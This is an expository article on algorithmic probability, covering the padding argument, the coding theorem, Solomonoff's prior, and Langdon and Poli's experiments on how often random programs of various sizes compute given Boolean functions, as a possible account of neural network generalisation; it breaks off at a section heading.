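# Does a random program's size change its chance of computing a given function, and does that explain generalisation?

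## What does it mean to draw a program at random?

Algorithmic probability is the chance that a computer produces a given output when it runs a randomly chosen program. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in the early 1960s as a basis for predicting from data. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures how complex an object is by the length of the programs that produce it. Large neural networks have brought the idea new attention. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training to fit a body of examples. Many networks have more weights than examples and could fit almost any labels, yet they often predict new cases well. One proposed explanation treats the network as a kind of program and its weights as the program's text. It depends on what fraction of all programs of a given size compute a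 particular function, and whether that fraction changes as the programs get bigger.

### Programs and functions

A function pairs every input with one output. Sorting, for example, pairs the list 3, 1, 2 with the list 1, 2, 3. A program is a text that a machine can follow to get from the input to the output, and many programs can compute the same function. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (Yanofsky, 2010) gives the example of four programs for sorting. Two of them, by Ann and by Bob, implement mergesort, which cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. The other two implement quicksort, which picks one element, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this on both parts. Ann's text differs a little from Bob's and a great deal from either quicksort, but all four compute the same function. Even the function that always returns 0 has infinitely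 many programs, since a program can do any amount of arithmetic, discard the result and return 0.

A program may contain dead code, meaning bits that one can change without changing what the program computes, such as those in a comment or in stored text that no instruction uses.

Drawing programs uniformly therefore doesn't give every function the same chance, as drawing functions uniformly would. A function with many programs comes up more often than one with few. Counting the programs for each function is hard because, as *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* points out, no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. Experimenters instead run the programs on a fixed, finite list of inputs and compare the outputs. Each function can then be written as the string of its outputs, so definitions that apply to strings also apply to functions. For example, a yes-or-no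 function of seven binary inputs has 128 cases, so 128 bits describe it completely.

### Machines, complexity and probability

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer. Chaitin (1975), in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, builds one by numbering all the other machines. The universal machine reads zeros until it comes to a 1, and the number of zeros is the number of the machine to imitate. The rest of the input is the program for that machine. A program for machine 5 needs the prefix 000001, which makes it six bits longer. The prefix is the same for every program written for machine 5, and fixed additions like this are why so many statements in the field hold only "up to a constant".

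A program halts if it finishes and leaves an output. Some programs loop forever instead, and there is no general method for telling in advance which ones will.

The machine must also detect where a program ends. In a prefix-free language, every program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another. Numbers can be encoded the same way. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) writes a whole number in binary and puts one zero in front of it for every digit after the first. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 00101. After counting the two leading zeros, the machine reads three more digits and stops, so the number needs no separate end mark.

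The table shows an invented machine with four programs. It is far too small to be universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Program | Result | Chance under coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | prints A | 1/2 |
| 10 | prints B | 1/4 |
| 110 | prints A | 1/8 |
| 111 | runs forever | 1/8 |

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine U:

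K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x,

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. On the small machine K(A) is 1 and K(B) is 2. On a real one, a string of one hundred 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print the symbol 1 a hundred times. Most strings of a hundred bits have no program much shorter than the string itself.

The algorithmic probability of x adds up the chances of all the programs that produce it:

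P(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p for which U(p) = x.

Each bit of a program matches a coin flip with probability one half, so P(x) is the chance that a stream of coin flips begins with a program for x. On the small machine, P(A) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 and P(B) = 1/4. The remaining 1/8 is the probability of the program that never halts. The probabilities on a universal machine also add up to less than one because some programs never halt. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) uses the string of a hundred 1s to show the effect of flipping coins for the program instead of the output. When the flips are the output, every string of that length has probability 2^-100, about 10^-30, but when they are the program, the hundred 1s are far more likely than a patternless string. By the coding theorem, P(x) equals 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor. Changing the universal machine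 also changes P(x) by at most a constant factor.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed such probabilities as a starting point for prediction. Before any data arrive, each sequence of symbols gets a probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. One then predicts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations. Solomonoff offered four models of this kind, with few rigorous results, and was not certain they were all equivalent. Sterkenburg (2026) recounts in *Solomonoff Induction* that Leonid Levin made the approach mathematically rigorous in 1970 and 1971. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, extended it from sequences to pairs of questions and answers, giving each candidate function from questions to answers an initial weight of about 2^-l, where l is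 the length of the function's shortest description.

### Ways of drawing

The simplest scheme fixes a length N and gives every program of that length the same chance. The programming language in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) has five instructions and a halt symbol, so there are 5 programs with one instruction, 25 with two and 5^N with N. A function's share is the fraction of these programs that compute it. On a prefix-free machine, "a program of length N" is ambiguous. It can mean a program that ends exactly at bit N. For N = 3, the small machine has only two such programs, 110 and 111, and one of them prints A. It can also mean a tape of N random bits, of which the machine reads as many as it needs. For N = 3, all eight strings then count, and five of them print A.

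A second scheme draws uniformly among all programs up to some cutoff length. The forum post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* considers a cutoff of 10^90 bytes. If every string of bits counts as a program, this is nearly the same as drawing only from programs of exactly the cutoff length, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs. Just over half of the programs have the maximum length, and 99.9% are within nine bits of it.

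With coin flips, nobody chooses a length in advance. The flips continue until they spell out a complete program, so a program p has probability 2^-|p|. A 10-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a 20-bit one. Under the two uniform schemes, a short program is no more likely than a long one in the same draw. The forum post's question is whether the explicit preference for short programs is needed, or whether simple functions are already more likely because more programs compute them.

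Programs can also be expression trees. The formula "(x and y) or not x" is a tree with operations at the branching points and variables at the tips. We can draw such a tree by picking a shape at random among all those of a given size and then labelling each point at random. We can also grow the tree from its root, deciding at each point whether to branch again, but this favours different shapes. Yanofsky writes programs for whole-number arithmetic as trees too, with a few basic functions at the tips and ways of combining them at the branching points. Programs like these always halt.

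For neural networks, the text of the program is a list of weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. To draw a network at random, one fixes its layout and draws every weight from some probability distribution. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this up to 10^10 times for a network with seven binary inputs and counted how often each function appeared. There are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, so if all were equally likely, none would be expected to appear twice. The choice of weight distribution had very little effect on the overall pattern of frequencies.

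### Three sizes

Most confusion on this subject comes from using the word "length" for three quantities. Suppose ten coin flips fill a tape with 1101011001, and the small machine runs it. The drawn length N is 10. The machine reads 110, prints A and stops, so the number of bits read is 3. The shortest program for A has length 1, which is A's Kolmogorov complexity. The experimenter chooses N, the number of bits read depends on which program the flips produce, and Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the output and the machine. For a network, N is the number of weights.

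The three can differ greatly. Chaitin explains algorithmic probability with a tape that extends endlessly to the right and has a coin toss in each square. The drawn length is then infinite, although any program that halts has read only finitely many bits. So the claim that "long programs are unlikely" is about the number of bits read, not N, and it is true in the sense that each particular long program has a small chance.

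A machine can also read bits that don't affect its output. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* distinguishes bits that a machine never reaches, because it has entered an endless loop, from bits that it treats as a comment. A prefix-free program can contain a long comment that the machine must read through to find the end.

A machine that has produced an output x from coin flips can quite easily have read many more bits than K(x). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) contains a theorem that puts the chance that the program was k bits longer than K(x) at no more than a constant times 2^-k. This bound is correct for any single program of that length but not for all of them together, because there may be nearly 2^k of them. For example, a program can begin with a number d, continue with d bits that the machine reads and ignores, and end with the shortest program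 for x. There are 2^d ways to fill in the ignored bits, and each has probability 2^-d, so these two factors cancel exactly. The only other extra bits are those that encode d, about 2 log₂ d in the number code above, plus a constant. The combined chance of these padded programs therefore falls roughly as 1/d², which is much slower than 2^-d.

### Three events

When the aim is to learn a function from examples, a randomly drawn program can succeed in three ways: it can fit the data, it can compute the true function, and it can predict unseen cases well. An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how these come apart. The functions take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another, with arithmetic modulo 19, so that counting starts again at 0 after 18. There are three training examples (m = 3): 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Two functions that fit them are

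f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The function f₁ gives 0 at input 0, and f₂ gives 9. Suppose f₁ is the true function. The product in f₂ is zero only at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits the data but is wrong on all sixteen unseen inputs. If we change only f₁'s value at 0, from 0 to 9, the altered function also fits the data and also differs from the true function, but it is right on fifteen of the sixteen unseen inputs.

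Fitting the data is by itself little help in predicting unseen inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues count 19^16 functions that fit the three examples, about 288 quintillion, and equally many of them take each possible value at 0. A function drawn uniformly from this set would be right on an unseen input one time in nineteen, no better than guessing. Any advantage over guessing has to come from drawing programs instead of functions.

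If the labels contain no errors, every program that computes the true function fits them. The chance that a random program fits is therefore at least the share of programs that compute the true function. To show that a program that fits is also likely to predict well, we must also compare the share of programs that fit and predict well with the share that fit and predict badly.

### The claim

The usual worry about large models is easy to reproduce with polynomials. In this arithmetic there are 19² = 361 straight lines of the form a₁x + a₀, and 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Exactly one line fits the three examples, and it is the true function f₁. Nineteen of the polynomials of degree three or less fit, and eighteen of these are wrong on every unseen input. Adding two coefficients therefore cuts f₁'s share of the class from 1 in 361 to 1 in 130,321. It also cuts the chance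 that a randomly drawn polynomial is correct, given that it fits the examples, from certainty to 1 in 19.

But every setting of these coefficients gives a different function, whereas different programs can compute the same function because programs can contain dead code. *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* gives an early result on how this may matter. On simple model computers, the distribution of programs' scores on a task tends to a limit as the programs get longer. The claim to be tested is that, once N is large enough for some program of length N to compute a given function, the share of programs of that length that compute it depends on the function's Kolmogorov complexity and hardly at all on N. If the same is true when N is the number of weights in a network, extra weights do not make the true function harder to draw by chance, nor do they favour wrong functions that fit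 the data. A randomly drawn network that fits its training data could then predict about as well with far more weights than training examples as with barely enough weights to fit them.

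## Why would longer programs compute a given function just as often?

When a program marks its own end, the machine stops reading there, so the bits that follow don't affect the output. A long random text can therefore begin with any short program and compute what that program computes. Each extra bit doubles both the number of texts that begin with that program and the total number of texts, so the proportion stays the same. This is called the padding argument. *The Coding Theorem*, a forum post that proves the theorem from first principles, credits the name to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, after Matthias Dellago and Lucius Bushnaq had independently rediscovered the argument.

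### Padding a short program

Let x be a finite output, such as the truth table of a yes-or-no function, and let p be the shortest program for x on a prefix-free universal machine. By definition p has K(x) bits, or K for short. Now fill a tape with N random bits, where N is at least K. The machine prints x whenever the first K bits on the tape spell out p. The other N − K bits can be anything, so at least 2^(N−K) of the tapes print x. There are 2^N tapes in all, and

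share of x ≥ 2^(N−K) / 2^N = 2^-K.

The drawn length has cancelled out.

In some languages, a padded text must open with an extra instruction, such as "run the program that follows and ignore everything after it". If that instruction takes c bits, at least 2^(N−K−c) texts of length N compute x, so the share is at least 2^(−K−c). The constant c depends on the language but not on x or N.

Suppose one function has a 1,000-bit program and another has a 2,000-bit program, and take c to be zero.

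| Drawn length N | Tapes that begin with the 1,000-bit program | Tapes that begin with the 2,000-bit program | Fractions of all tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2^500 | none | 2^-1000 and 0 |
| 3,000 | 2^2000 | 2^1000 | 2^-1000 and 2^-2000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^999,000 | 2^998,000 | 2^-1000 and 2^-2000 |

A 1,500-bit tape has no room for the longer program. On any tape with room for both, the shorter program has 2^1000 times as many padded copies, whether the tape holds 3,000 bits or a million. So the fraction doesn't shrink as the tape gets longer, but it can still be tiny, since 2^-1000 is about 10^-301.

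The position of the padding affects how many padded copies a program has. Suppose the ignored bits form a comment that ends at a closing quotation mark, in a language with 256 eight-bit characters. A random comment of 1,000 bits has 125 characters and about a 61% chance of containing no closing mark. For a comment of a million bits, the chance is about 10^-212, so the number of padded copies grows more slowly than the number of texts. A header that gives the comment's length solves this problem, but the header gets longer as the comment does. Padding placed after the end of the program can contain any characters and needs no header.

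### Machines with no room for padding

The argument therefore depends on the machine, and it can fail even on one that is well suited to measuring Kolmogorov complexity. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) call a machine optimal if its shortest programs are at most a constant number of bits longer than those of any other machine. They construct an optimal machine on which no two programs of the same length print the same output. It imitates an ordinary optimal machine. Whenever an n-bit program halts there, the new machine assigns its output to the first unused n-bit string, unless that output already has an n-bit program. The shortest program for each output keeps its original length, so Kolmogorov complexity is unchanged. But each output now has at most one program of each length, so its share of n-bit programs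 is at most 2^-n, a bound that halves with every added bit.

C. P. Schnorr's stricter condition excludes this machine. For every other language, it requires a procedure that translates programs into the machine's language, always finishes, and lengthens them by at most a constant. Bienvenu and colleagues give a simple machine that meets the condition. Its input starts with a program's code, with every bit doubled, and then the marker 01, so the code 101 becomes 11001101. The rest of the input is data for that program. The program can ignore this data, so extra bits can be added without changing the function it computes.

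Schnorr also proved that the programs of any two such machines can be paired one to one, so that the two programs in each pair have the same output and differ in length by at most a constant. So if padding is possible on one machine, it is possible on all of them, provided that one draws from all programs of up to N bits. This may not hold for programs of exactly N bits, because a language could have no working programs of even length.

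### The coding theorem

Padding gives only a lower bound on the share, because it counts the copies of a single program. Other programs for x may work quite differently, and the padding argument does not rule out that they far outnumber the padded copies at large N.

For a tape of random bits, the share of x at drawn length N is the sum of 2^-|q| over all programs q for x with at most N bits. This sum never falls as N grows, since a longer tape still has the same programs at its start. It climbs towards the algorithmic probability P(x), and the coding theorem limits how far it can climb:

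2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^c × 2^-K(x),

where c depends on the machine but not on x. *The Coding Theorem* credits the first proof to Levin in 1974, and Chaitin's 1975 paper contains another. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x). The right-hand one says that an output with many programs must also have a short one. Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, puts the key idea as a rule of exchange: if k programs of n bits print x, then some program of about n − log₂ k bits prints it too, up to a constant. A thousand or so programs of 100 bits can be exchanged for one of about 90 bits plus the constant.

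The proof constructs the short program. This program starts by running all programs in parallel, one step at a time, so that endless loops don't hold up the rest. Whenever a program q halts with output x, the short program adds 2^-|q| to a running total for x. That total approaches P(x) from below, although no general procedure can compute P(x) exactly.

Each time the total for x passes 2^-n for a new whole number n, the procedure reserves a codeword of n + 1 bits for x. If the total passes several of these thresholds at once, only the highest counts. For example, if the first program to print x has 20 bits, the total becomes 2^-20, which is above 2^-21, so x gets a codeword of 22 bits. If 1,023 more 20-bit programs later print x, the total reaches 2^-10, which is above 2^-11, so x gets a codeword of 12 bits.

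Are there enough codewords to go round? A codeword of b bits uses up a fraction 2^-b of all possible bit sequences, namely those that begin with it. If 2^-n is the highest threshold that the total for x ever passes, the codewords for x use up at most

2^-(n+1) + 2^-(n+2) + 2^-(n+3) + ... = 2^-n,

which is less than P(x). Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to at most one, the codewords fit. Chaitin also shows that they can be handed out one at a time, without knowledge of later requests. The proof, by N. J. Pippenger, pictures the codewords as pieces of a line of length one, where a codeword of b bits occupies a piece of length 2^-b. Always taking the leftmost free piece of the right size never leaves the free space too fragmented for a later request.

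The codewords are the programs of a new machine. Given a codeword, this machine reruns the procedure until it reserves that codeword, then prints the matching output. The universal machine can simulate the new machine if a fixed prefix is added to the front of each codeword. The shortest codeword for x has at most −log₂ P(x) + 2 bits, so K(x) is at most that number plus the length of the prefix.

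The prefix has to contain the entire procedure, so the theorem is less useful for small cases. Saving eight bits, from 20 to 12, doesn't help if the prefix takes 50. The theorem is useful when the number of programs would imply a saving of hundreds of bits.

Chaitin shows that x has at most 2^(n+c) programs that are no more than n bits longer than its shortest program. Padding the shortest program alone gives nearly that many. Even if each padded copy must state the length of its filler, in the number code described earlier, there are about 2^n/n² copies, up to a constant factor.

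### Programs that know their own length

On the tape, the machine has no access to N, but a program stored in a file can look up the file's size and use it in its calculation. Its output may then depend on N, and the ceiling has to allow for this.

Write K(x|N) for the length of the shortest program that produces x when the machine receives N for free. The previous proof carries over. For a fixed N, run all 2^N texts in parallel and add 2^-N to the total for x whenever one of them prints x. The totals again add up to at most one, so codewords fit as before, and anyone who knows N can decode them. The result is

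share of x at drawn length N ≤ 2^(−K(x|N)+c).

This is a case of the conditional coding theorem, which covers any collection of probabilities that one can approximate from below given some side information (here, N). Vitanyi (2012) observed that researchers had cited this version without a complete written proof, and set out to supply one.

The floor contains K(x) and the ceiling contains K(x|N), so the remaining question is how far apart these can be. A program for x can begin with a program for N and continue with a program that turns N into x. Hence K(x) is at most K(x|N) + K(N), plus a constant. For a language that allows padding at a fixed cost, the two bounds together are

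2^(−K(x)−c) ≤ share of x at drawn length N ≤ 2^(−K(x)+K(N)+c),

once N is large enough to hold the shortest program and the padding instruction. The two constants c may differ.

K(N) is small because one can describe N by stating how many binary digits it has and then listing them. One million has 20 binary digits, and the number 20 takes nine bits in the code described earlier, so the whole description takes 29 bits. In general this method needs about log₂ N + 2 log₂ log₂ N bits, so the share can vary by a factor of at most about N × (log₂ N)², apart from the constants. For a function with a complexity of 1,000 bits and a drawn length of a million, that is the difference between a share of about 10^-301 and one of about 10^-292. Round numbers have much shorter descriptions, so the share can vary even less at those lengths.

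A function's share of random programs can vary with the length drawn. Take the function of 20 binary inputs that answers yes only when the inputs spell out the number 739,402. Suppose the instruction "answer yes if the input equals the length of this text, and ignore the rest of the text" takes 60 bits. At length 739,402, every text that begins with those 60 bits computes the function, so its share is at least 2^-60. At length two million, the same instruction always answers no, because 20 bits can only spell out numbers up to 1,048,575. A program for the original function must then contain the number 739,402, which takes about 29 more bits, so the share drops to roughly 2^-89. At length 739,403 the share is high again, because a program can subtract one from its own length.

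These are peaks, and the lower bound of 2^(−K(x)−c) still holds between them. They occur only for functions closely related to N. Most functions that people would want to learn are unrelated to the size of the program that computes them, so for these K(x|N) is nearly the same as K(x).

We can also require a program on a prefix-free machine to end exactly at bit N. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* points out that the fraction of N-bit strings that are halting programs then goes to zero as N grows, so the fraction that compute any particular x does too. The padding argument still holds for x's share of the strings that are complete programs. Consider programs that consist of a shortest program for N, a shortest program for x, and filler up to bit N. The machine computes N and counts the bits it has read, so it can determine how much filler to read. There are at least 2^(N−K(N)−K(x)−c)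 such programs. By the coding theorem, applied to a machine that prints the length of each program it runs, at most 2^(N−K(N)+c) programs halt at exactly bit N. Dividing the first number by the second cancels K(N), so x's share is again at least 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor.

All these bounds apply to finite outputs. A function with infinitely many inputs needs separate treatment, because no finite list of its values identifies it.

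### Does Solomonoff's prior count simplicity twice?

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any data, and Solomonoff's uses the coin-flip weights 2^-|p|. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq uses the example of forecasting a video of a whirlpool. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits makes one prediction, and the shortest program for a rival prediction has 2,000 bits. Adding dead code to the shorter program gives nearly 2^1000 different programs of 2,000 bits that all make the first prediction (exactly 2^(1000−G), where G is the number of bits needed to mark off the dead code). The simpler prediction therefore seems to be far ahead before any weighting by length, and the weighting then appears to favour it a second time.

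The replies show that it doesn't. Each padded copy has 2,000 bits, so its weight is only 2^-2000. All 2^(1000−G) copies together weigh 2^(−1000−G), and adding them to the original program gives

2^-1000 × (1 + 2^-G).

If G is 20, the padded copies add about one part in a million to the original program's weight. Allowing dead code of every possible length doesn't change the weight much, because the programs must remain prefix-free, so the combined weight of all the padded copies can never exceed that of the original. The rival 2,000-bit program also has padded copies, which raise its weight by about the same proportion. The simpler prediction therefore starts ahead by a factor of about 2^1000, rather than the 2^2000 it would be if simplicity counted twice.

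The weight of a program p, 2^-|p|, is the fraction of all longer tapes that begin with p, so it is the same quantity as the number of padded copies. Solomonoff had already added a condition "to prevent double counting". In that version, a program may go on printing after x, and a bit string counts as a program for x only if it would no longer print x without its last bit. Without this condition, the sum would include the weight of p as well as the weights of p followed by 0 and p followed by 1, although these two longer strings together cover exactly the same tapes as p.

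Bushnaq's alternative prior gives every program below 10^90 bytes the same probability and lets the probabilities fall exponentially only beyond that length. The two-sided bound lets us compare this prior with Solomonoff's. In a language where padding needs little overhead, an output x gets at least 2^(−K(x)−c) from the uniform part. The upper bound also holds, with the cutoff in place of N, even if programs can look up their own length. The cutoff, about 8 × 10^90 bits, is a round number with a very short description, so K(N) is small. The two priors agree to within a modest factor on any output whose shortest program is well below the cutoff. They can disagree on outputs that need more than 10^90 bytes, but no one will ever observe such an output. So Bushnaq's conclusion that equal weights below a large cutoff are practically as good as Solomonoff's is correct for languages of this kind.

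Under the uniform prior, a long program is exactly as probable as a short one, but a complex output is still exponentially less probable than a simple one because fewer programs produce it. The usual presentation does not distinguish this preference for simple outputs from a preference for short programs.

Without a cutoff on length, programs can't all have the same positive probability, because there are infinitely many of them and the total would be infinite. One of the replies to Bushnaq goes further and argues that any probabilities that add up to one must fall at least exponentially with length, because the number of programs of up to n bits grows exponentially with n. If all 2^N strings of N bits are programs, their average probability cannot be more than 2^-N. A slower decrease, such as a probability of 1/N² for each program of N bits, would give the 20-bit programs alone a total probability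 of more than 2,000.

The counting argument constrains only average probabilities. A prior could still give half of its total probability to a single program of a million bits. A rule for each program requires the further assumption that programs of equal length should get equal probability, which the counting argument does not prove.

The same reply extends the argument from programs to outputs. Each string has a shortest program that prints it. These programs are all different, and each is at most a constant c bits longer than its string, since a program can contain the string and print it. So there are at least 2^n shortest programs of up to n + c bits, and the average probability of their outputs cannot exceed 2^-n. Solomonoff's prior, at about 2^-K(x), falls off with complexity almost as slowly as any prior can.

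Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, studies machines that print their output bit by bit from an endless random input. In the standard definition, the input comes from fair coin flips. Sterkenburg proves that any other computable source of random bits gives exactly the same class of priors, as long as no single endless sequence has a positive probability and the universal machine is compatible with the source. One such source is a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, which gives a program of ten 1s a probability of about 0.35 instead of 1/1,024, and a program of ten 0s a probability of one in ten billion. The preference for short programs therefore comes from the combination of the fair coin and the machine, and a different combination can produce the same prior while giving programs of equal length different probabilities.

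## Is this borne out for programs that always finish?

Logical formulas are the easiest programs to check, because every formula yields an answer and the short ones are few enough to count by hand. For example, formulas can be built from one variable x, its negation "not x", and the connectives "and" and "or". The size of such a formula is the number of times x appears, negated or not, so "x or (x and not x)" has size 3. These formulas can compute only four functions: always true, always false, x, and not x.

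There are eight formulas of size 2, because there are two connectives and each of the two places can hold x or not x. Two of them, "x or not x" and "not x or x", are always true. The counts for larger sizes follow from those for smaller ones. A formula with "or" at the top is always true if at least one side is always true, or if one side computes x and the other computes not x. A formula with "and" at the top is always true only if both sides are. *Random Boolean expressions* (Gardy, 2006) turns these rules into equations, which give the following counts.

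| Size | Formulas | Always true | Share that is always true | Share that computes x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 640 | 168 | 0.2625 | 0.2375 |
| 5 | 7,168 | 1,920 | 0.2679 | 0.2321 |
| 6 | 86,016 | 23,360 | 0.2716 | 0.2284 |
| Limit | | | 0.2887 | 0.2113 |

From size 5 to size 6, the number of formulas grows twelvefold, but the share that is always true changes by less than 0.004. Gardy solves the equations exactly and finds that this share tends to 1/(2√3), or about 0.2887. The limit is the same when drawing from all formulas up to a maximum size. It becomes 0.2888 if "x and y" and "y and x" count as one formula.

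The padding argument doesn't carry over directly to formulas, because a formula has no end mark after which the machine stops reading. But formulas can still contain dead code. For instance, "x and (x or R)" computes x whatever formula R is, so R can be any size.

### Experiments with larger formulas

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli worked on genetic programming, which evolves programs by selection and random variation. They had noticed on one task that random programs of different lengths did about equally well, once they were long enough. In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces* (1998), they tested whether this held for all 256 yes-or-no functions of three inputs. Their programs were expression trees built from four operations: AND, OR, NAND ("not and") and NOR ("not or"). A tree's size is its number of tips plus its number of branching points. Renaming the inputs turns some functions into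 others, so the 256 functions fall into 80 classes, and functions in the same class are computed by equal shares of the trees of each size. Langdon and Poli ran every tree of size up to 13, including about 1.2 billion of size 13 alone. At each larger size they tested, up to 255, they drew 10 million trees at random.

A function can't appear in trees smaller than the smallest one that computes it, and this minimum size is larger for harder functions. Above it, a function's share of trees rises quickly and then levels off, except that easy functions start with a high share and fall to their level, as x does in the table above. John Koza, who had earlier compared genetic programming with random search on these functions, used only random trees of size 41 and assumed that they were typical of all sizes. The levelling off supports his assumption, but it is hard to see for the rarest functions,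 because a function with a share of one in ten million turns up only about once in a sample of ten million trees.

Six inputs allow 2^64 functions, far too many to survey, so Langdon and Poli picked the two generally considered the easiest and the hardest. The easy one always returns yes, and the hard one, even parity, returns yes when an even number of the inputs are 1. They scored each tree by how many of the 64 cases it got right. On parity, 90% of the trees scored exactly 32. Any tree that ignores one of the six inputs must get this score, because flipping that input changes the correct output but not the tree's. Among 10 million trees at each size, every score was between 27 and 37. The distribution of scores hardly changed with size, but no tree solved the problem, so this experiment doesn't measure the share of trees that compute parity.

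That share became measurable when Langdon and Poli added XOR ("one or the other but not both") to the four operations, because a chain of XORs computes parity directly. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.34 to 0.92 and again depended very little on size. Among the three-input functions, the two parity functions became much more common, and the gap between common and rare functions narrowed. Changing the language therefore changes the plateaus' heights, as the constant in the coding theorem allows, but they remain roughly flat.

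Full trees, in which every tip is at the same depth, gave different results. Langdon and Poli studied them separately because the usual way to generate a starting population in genetic programming makes about half of the trees full. Three-input parity was far more common among full trees than among trees in general. For six inputs, 35% of full trees computed either "always yes" or "always no", against 18% of all trees. The shares also varied with depth, although the variation seemed to fade in bigger trees.

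Full trees are very rare among all trees of the same size, so they barely affect the overall shares. Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* gives the typical depth of a random binary tree with n branching points as about 2√(πn). For a thousand branching points that is about 112 levels, whereas a full tree of nearly the same size has ten.

Langdon and Poli first saw the plateau on a task in which a simulated ant must collect 89 pieces of food along a winding trail on a 32 by 32 grid. The program can move the ant forward, turn it left or right, and test for food ahead. It runs repeatedly until a time limit, so it always finishes. The shortest solutions have 11 symbols. Langdon later listed how many random programs one has to try to solve the task at different lengths, by a standard measure of search effort: about 400,000 at length 18, 1.2 million at length 25, 2.7 million at length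 50 and 4.7 million at length 500. Solutions therefore become about twelve times rarer between lengths 18 and 500. Most of this drop comes before length 50, and the effort less than doubles between lengths 50 and 500.

Langdon and Poli cautioned that 261 problems don't prove a general rule. Sampling also can't distinguish a share that has settled from one that is still falling very slowly, and in some of the cases below the share does fall that slowly.

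### Straight-line programs

Langdon went on to prove that shares settle as straight-line programs get longer. These programs are lists of instructions that a machine carries out once each, in order, on a fixed amount of memory. The proof uses a list of what memory contains when the same program runs on each possible input. After each random instruction, the probabilities for the next list depend only on the current list, which makes the sequence of lists a Markov chain. Under mild conditions, such as having an instruction that sometimes leaves memory unchanged, the probability of each list tends to a limit as the program grows. The list records what the program computes, so the share of each function tends to a limit too.

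For most such machines, however, the limit is zero for every interesting function. Langdon's smallest example has one bit of memory, which holds the input at the start and the output at the end, and four equally likely instructions: set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or do nothing. A program's output depends on its input only if the program contains no "set" instructions. The chance of that is 1/2 for one instruction, 1/4 for two and 1/1,024 for ten. As programs get longer, the share that always output 0 approaches half, as does the share that always output 1.

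The same thing happens with larger memories whenever some instructions lose information. An AND that overwrites one of its own inputs can turn two different memory states into the same one. Every later instruction then has the same effect on both, so the program gives the same output for the two inputs that led to them. In a long enough program, such mergers eventually leave all the inputs in the same state, and the output is constant. Langdon (2002), in *How many Good Programs are there?*, finds that most of the functions are constants and that most of the rest are parsimonious. Langdon (2003), in *Convergence of Program Fitness Landscapes*, also finds that changing a single instruction has no effect on almost all straight-line programs.

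Padding fails on these machines because every extra instruction runs and may overwrite the answer or the inputs. Langdon notes that if instructions can read the inputs but not change them, straight-line programs behave like trees, where every leaf reads the original input however large the tree is.

The number of instructions needed to approach the limit depends heavily on the machine. It can be exponential in the number of bits of memory, as it is for a machine that can only count up or down. For a machine that uses AND, NAND, OR and NOR, Langdon's bound for the output on a single input is about ½N(log m + 4), where N is the number of bits of memory and m the number of output bits. With 64 bits of memory and 8 bits of output, this is roughly 200 instructions. *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs* gives a bound for machines whose instructions are chosen at random, which depends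 only on the number of output bits and the number of instructions available. These bounds are for how often each output appears for a given input, and the distribution of functions can take much longer to settle because all the inputs have to merge.

Reversible machines, which lose no information, have a different kind of limit. Each memory state determines the one before it, so two different inputs can never lead to the same state. Langdon shows that long programs on large reversible machines are equally likely to compute every reversible function. Three bits have 8! = 40,320 reversible functions. If the instructions can build all of them, and one instruction does nothing, each function's share of programs approaches 1/40,320 as the programs get longer. This limiting share doesn't depend on the drawn length, as the claim requires, but it doesn't depend on the function's complexity either,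 so a random program is no more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one.

The same is true of formulas built only from XOR. Two copies of the same input cancel, so such a formula computes the parity of the inputs that appear an odd number of times. Suppose there are six inputs and we label the tips at random. With a large even number of tips, 32 functions are possible and all are about equally likely, including the parity of all six inputs. That function is impossible with an odd number of tips, so its share of formulas alternates between about 1/32 and zero as tips are added one at a time, and has no limit. Langdon (1999) calls parity built this way a needle in a haystack, because a formula that leaves out even one input gets exactly half the test cases right, and so its score doesn't show how close it is to the solution. XOR never creates dead code, whereas AND and OR can,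 because one of their inputs can fix the output regardless of the other.

### The exact theory of and/or formulas

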